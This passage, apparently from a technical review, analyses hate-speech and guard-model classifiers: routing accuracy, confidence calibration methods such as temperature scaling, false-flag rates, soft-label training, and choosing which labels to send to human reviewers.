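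FAID had the highest accuracy on all four datasets tested. On SBIC it reached 82.3%, compared with 79.6% for DuPL, a system in which language models debate each message, and 75.4% for GPT-4 with five examples. On LHd, which appears to be Latent Hatred, FAID reached 69.6%, DuPL 66.9% and GPT-4 64.5%. FAID was also faster than DuPL, taking 1.8 seconds per SBIC message instead of 6.4, because it averaged about 0.7 calls to a large model per message and DuPL averaged 2.47.

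The comparison favours FAID somewhat, because its targeted branch trains on the unlabelled test messages. A platform could do the same with a backlog of posts, but not with a single new one. FAID's accuracy also depends on the language model, and fell to 76.7% on SBIC when DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4.

To test the routing, the researchers gave each category to the other branches. Accuracy on SBIC was as follows:

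| Category | Small BERT model | Explanation and repeated training | Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 81.6% | 75.2% | 88.8% |
| Targeted | 66.6% | 84.5% | 81.6% |
| Context-dependent | 66.2% | 71.3% | 80.9% |

The specialised branches were best for the two harder categories on all four datasets. FAID uses the small model for shallow messages to save time, but the playbook was 4 to 7 points more accurate on those messages in three of the four datasets.

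Replacing FAID's router with an ordinary BERT classifier, which chose the right category only 49% of the time, cut overall accuracy on SBIC to 51.9%. Sending messages to the wrong branch shouldn't by itself lower accuracy that far, since every cell in the table above is at least 66%. Perhaps the researchers retrained the branches on the wrongly sorted messages. When people chose the categories, accuracy was 82.9%, barely above FAID's own result, so a better router would add little on this dataset.

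These figures don't show whether FAID reduces false flags. The paper reports accuracy and F1, and describes F1 as the score for the hateful class. But several methods have F1 scores within 0.05 points of their accuracy, which is typical of an average over both classes. The F1 scores may not all measure the same thing, so they are a poor basis for calculating false-positive rates.

Wang, Tao and colleagues report that FAID both flagged harmless comments and missed hostile ones. It wrongly flagged a Chinese comment that praises a gamer, with swearing, as a maniac whose skills are "absolutely sick". The router had treated the comment as shallow and sent it to the small model, which flagged it because of the aggressive words. Routing made this error more likely, because a message full of hostile words looks easy to classify and so gets the least scrutiny. FAID also failed to flag a remark that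 a woman who was promoted quickly must know how to "communicate with male bosses", and the sentence "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities", which alludes to the persecution of minorities.

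## Can confidence be repaired and used to decide what people review?

A developer can correct a trained model's confidence by adjusting its output probabilities, without retraining it. This can bring average confidence into line with accuracy. But a moderator looking for mistakes needs wrong labels to have lower confidence than right ones, and the standard correction can't change whether they do.

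### Temperature scaling

The standard correction is temperature scaling, from Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper. Let $z$ be the gap between a model's logits for "hateful" and "harmless". The method divides the gap by a single number, $T$:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|z|/T}}$$

With no correction ($T = 1$), a gap of 3 gives 95% confidence. With $T = 2$, the gap shrinks to 1.5 and confidence falls to 82%. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples the model didn't train on.

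Dividing the gap between the logits by $T$ doesn't change the label, which depends only on which logit is larger. It also doesn't change how messages rank, so a message with a gap of 4 still ranks above one with a gap of 3, whatever the value of $T$. Precision, recall and AUROC therefore stay the same. A detector that flags "I am a gay man" with 95% confidence will still flag it after the correction, but with 82% confidence.

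In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured calibration and false positives on about 1,400 texts from seven safety benchmarks, including ToxiGen. All six general models were overconfident, with best temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Temperature scaling cut their expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama-3.1-8B needed the highest temperature, and scaling lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.12, but it wrongly flagged 94% of the harmless ToxiGen statements both before and after scaling.

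### Correcting a lean towards one label

Some of Llama's false flags depended more on the answer letters than on the text. Hu's prompt offered "(A)" for flagging and "(B)" for not flagging. Swapping the letters cut Llama's false-positive rate from 97% to 33% on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Temperature scaling can't correct this bias because it pulls every score towards 50% without favouring either label.

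Platt scaling can correct this because it also adds a constant to the logit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case where the constant is zero. The detector described earlier gave 82% confidence to every flag, although only 8% of its flags were right when 2% of messages were hostile. Adding ln(0.02/0.98), or about −3.9, to its logits lowers the 82% to the correct 8%. But every flag is now below 50%, so the detector flags nothing. Lowering the scores this way has the same effect on labels as raising the threshold.

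Contextual calibration estimates the lean without any labelled examples. The developer gives the model an empty input, such as a single space, and divides the probability of each label by the probability it received there:

$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid \text{empty})}$$

One version of the guard model Aegis gives a blank prompt only a 29% chance of being safe, so it is biased towards "unsafe". If it gives a message a 60% chance of being unsafe, correcting for this bias lowers that to 38%, and the message is no longer flagged.

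The method assumes that a model should be undecided about an empty input. That assumption is doubtful in moderation, because a blank message is harmless. WildGuard rates a blank prompt 99.5% likely to be safe, which is sensible, but the method treats this rating as bias. After the correction, WildGuard would flag any prompt it had rated more than 0.5% likely to be unsafe.

### What the corrections did for guard models

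*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on nine guard models, using 12 benchmarks made up mainly of chatbot prompts and responses. The models were often overconfident. Average ECE ranged from 14% to 29% on prompts and from 11% to 28% on responses.

The team fitted each temperature on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. The table averages the published results over guards and datasets, leaving out XSTest because a correction should look good on the data used to fit it:

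| Correction | ECE on prompts, six guards | ECE on responses, nine guards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| Contextual calibration | 22.1% | 26.4% |

With XSTest included, contextual calibration, which Liu and colleagues call "impressively effective" for prompts, lowered average ECE for five of the six guards by less than 3 points each and raised WildGuard's from 14% to 24%.

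Temperature scaling worked better when the team fitted it on 100 examples from the same source as the test data. For three versions of Llama Guard, this reduced ECE on one set of prompts from 20–29% to 16–20%, whereas temperatures fitted on XSTest had barely helped. Hu also fitted and tested on the same mixture of texts, which probably explains much of the larger improvement in that study. A platform would therefore need labelled examples of its own posts to fit the temperature.

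Most of the overconfidence in these guards did not come from false flags. In one benchmark of real chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of the harmless prompts and missed half of the toxic ones.

Newer guards aren't all well calibrated either. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an average ECE across several benchmarks of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for its own model, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then compares the two instead of predicting a verdict. Although it was the best-calibrated guard, it didn't make the fewest false flags. It wrongly blocked 12% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito", compared with 23% for WildGuard and 7% for Llama Guard 4.

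*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) also improved calibration through training. It trained guard models to be more robust to changes in wording, which reduced miscalibration about as much as temperature scaling did.

Results for chatbot safety may not carry over to social media. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 0.155 in Hu's tests. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026), its ECE was 0.433 on 435 comments from news sites, and it ranked toxic comments above harmless ones only 57% of the time. Part of the problem is a mismatch in definitions, since an insult can be toxic without breaking Llama Guard's safety rules.

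### Training on the annotators' votes

Training on soft labels tries to produce better probabilities from the start. If a share $p$ of annotators called a message hateful and the model gives that label a probability of $q$, the training loss is

$$-\,p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $q = p$, so a 3-to-2 vote pulls the model towards 60%.

The Learning With Disagreements competition compares ways of predicting such votes. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, which drew entries from 15 teams. That edition had no hate speech data, but two of its four datasets are relevant to sarcastic hostility. One contains about 7,000 English replies that people rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6. The other has 18,778 exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, with yes-or-no labels for irony.

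For irony, the score adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares for both labels, so it is twice the gap in the share who answered "ironic". For sarcasm, it measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. Suppose four people rate a reply 1, 1, 2 and 3. A system that predicts a rating of 1 from everyone scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 2)/4, or 0.75. Lower is better:

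| System | Sarcasm | Irony |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL (overall winner) | 0.746 | 0.422 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 |
| McMaster | 0.803 | 0.439 |
| PromotionGo | not entered | 0.428 |
| Always predicting the most common distribution | 1.170 | 0.518 |
| Random | 1.543 | 0.687 |

Opt-ICL's irony predictions were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that gives every exchange the same answer. The gain is modest for a system that first trained a language model on more than 40 datasets with a lot of disagreement. PromotionGo, an encoder trained directly on the competition's measure, did about as well on irony.

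Opt-ICL predicted each annotator's label separately, using that person's earlier labels as examples, then combined the predictions. The examples helped a lot, while age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference. Every annotator in the test was also in the training data, so the competition results don't show how well this would work for new people.

Preference training has done less well on a related task. *Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification* (Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2025) used about 4,000 sentences containing words whose hatefulness depends on context, each labelled by three people. The study asked two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models whether all, most, half, few or none of the annotators would find the word hateful. It then trained both models with DPO, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one.

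DPO raised macro F1 from 0.308 to 0.311 for the model that had already had preference training, but lowered it from 0.271 to 0.240 for the other. Even the better model was right only 39% of the time, compared with 33% for always answering "none". This may be partly because the training pairs taught the model that one answer was better than another, but not that "most" is a smaller mistake than "none" when the truth is "all". On the simpler task of predicting the majority label, DPO raised the first model's accuracy from 67.5% to 70.8% and left the second almost unchanged at 76%.

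### Sending doubtful messages to people

The usual way to use confidence is threshold routing. The system acts on labels above a chosen confidence and sends the rest to reviewers. Suppose that a detector labels 1,000 messages, gets 120 wrong, and sends everything below 90% confidence to review:

| Confidence | Messages | Wrong labels | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 850 | 90 | The detector |
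| Below 90% | 150 | 30 | A reviewer |

Reviewers see only 30 of the 120 errors. A random sample of 150 messages would contain about 18 errors, so using confidence to choose messages helps, but 90 wrong labels still take effect unchecked. MiniMax's errors in the identity-swap study were even more concentrated at high confidence.

Temperature scaling would lower the confidence of the 850 messages, and many would drop below 90%. Reviewers would catch more errors, but only because they would read far more messages. If the platform could still review only 150, it would have to lower the threshold and would select the same 150 messages as before.

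Hu's results show how much this varies between real models. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates:

| Model | Wrong labels per 1,000 | Errors seen by reviewing the least confident 20% | Errors seen by reviewing the least confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 136 | 57% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 173 | 42% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 255 | 34% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 322 | 28% | 62% |
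| Llama-3.1-8B | 464 | 25% | 64% |

For Llama, reviewing the least confident fifth was barely better than reviewing a random fifth. OLMo's confidence was almost as poor at identifying wrong labels, even though it had one of the lowest ECEs of the six models before any correction. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a hate moderation test, where one of its two models had a competitive Brier score but was weak at separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence.

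Deciding which cases people should review is hardest when almost every confidence score is extreme. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before its verdict and puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When the researchers allowed a false-positive rate of only 1%, this guard kept about a tenth of its recall. A guard that gave only a label had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%.

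Calibration matters more when a platform sets its threshold by cost. If reviewers are always right, a review is worthwhile when

$$P(\text{label is wrong}) \times \text{cost of a mistake} > \text{cost of a review}$$

Yadav's main example assigns a penalty of 5 to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing a harmless one, and 0.5 to a review. A comment with a 30% chance of being toxic should go to review, because the average penalty would be 1.5 for leaving it up and 0.7 for removing it, both higher than 0.5. At 60%, the average penalty for removal falls to 0.4, so the platform should remove the comment without review, even though 40% of such removals would be mistakes. People whose harmless posts are removed might reasonably object to how the penalties are set, and better calibration wouldn't address that objection.

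The rule also fails if the probabilities are wrong. When the inexpensive commercial model that Yadav tested gave comments a 97% chance of being toxic, only 49% of raters on average had called them toxic. A more flexible correction than temperature scaling reduced the model's ECE on a random sample of comments from 0.33 to 0.13.

A platform can also train a second, simpler model to predict when the first is wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained one on the first model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether its output marked the evidence or the policy as unclear. They tested it on about 900 labels from GPT-4o-mini, 150 of them wrong. Routing by the gap between GPT-4o-mini's two most probable answers sent 331 labels to people, while the trained predictor sent 148. The published F1 scores imply that the first set included 117 errors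 and the second 105, so the predictor caught slightly fewer errors but sent people only 43 correct labels instead of 214.

The paper reports that this cut costs by 71%, from $132 to $38. That overstates the saving, because its formula adds the cost of errors that get through and also subtracts the cost of errors that reviewers catch. At the paper's approximate prices, a review costs 64% as much as an error. If each error is counted once, the predictor costs as much as 140 errors, the simpler method as much as 245, and trusting every label as much as 150. The predictor is therefore only slightly cheaper than having no reviewers, though its advantage would be much larger if errors were more expensive.

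Reviewers are also scarce. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated people reviewing posts that a detector had selected. About 1,000 moderators could prevent a large share of engagement with hateful tweets in German, but a similar result in Arabic would require at least ten times as many.

### Using disagreement between models

Disagreement between models can reveal errors that one model makes confidently. Suppose two models each mislabel 120 of 1,000 messages. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 14 messages and disagree on about 211. Reviewing those 211 would expose about 106 of the first model's 120 errors. But if the models share 80 errors, they will disagree on 80 messages, and reviewers will see 40 of the first model's errors.

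Metin and Keküllüoğlu's Turkish data suggest that shared errors are a serious problem for sarcasm. Llama-3.3-70B also flagged most of the harmless sarcasm that GPT-4.1 had wrongly flagged, so comparing the two models would have exposed only 13 of GPT-4.1's 59 false flags. Models trained on similar text can learn the same associations with a group's name or a hostile word, so adding more such models won't help much. A model with different training data may be more useful even if it is less accurate.

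Letting models exchange answers about a message could make their errors more alike. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) includes a debate in which each model receives the other's label and reasoning before answering again. If their labels then match, one model may have changed its label only because of the other's answer, so a platform should also record their first answers.

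Running a second model on every message takes more compute. Yadav instead asked one model ten questions in a single call, including whether a comment was an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity. Uncertainty across six of the answers predicted which comments people disagreed about most, with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.46 for the model's ordinary confidence. The AUROC was only 0.52 on a hate speech dataset from another platform, so the questions probably need to fit what people disagree about in each setting.

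If false flags are the main concern, a platform can run the second model only on messages that the first one flags. In the earlier example where 2% of messages were hostile, the second model would check 2,140 of every 10,000 messages instead of all of them. This would not catch hostile messages that the first model missed.
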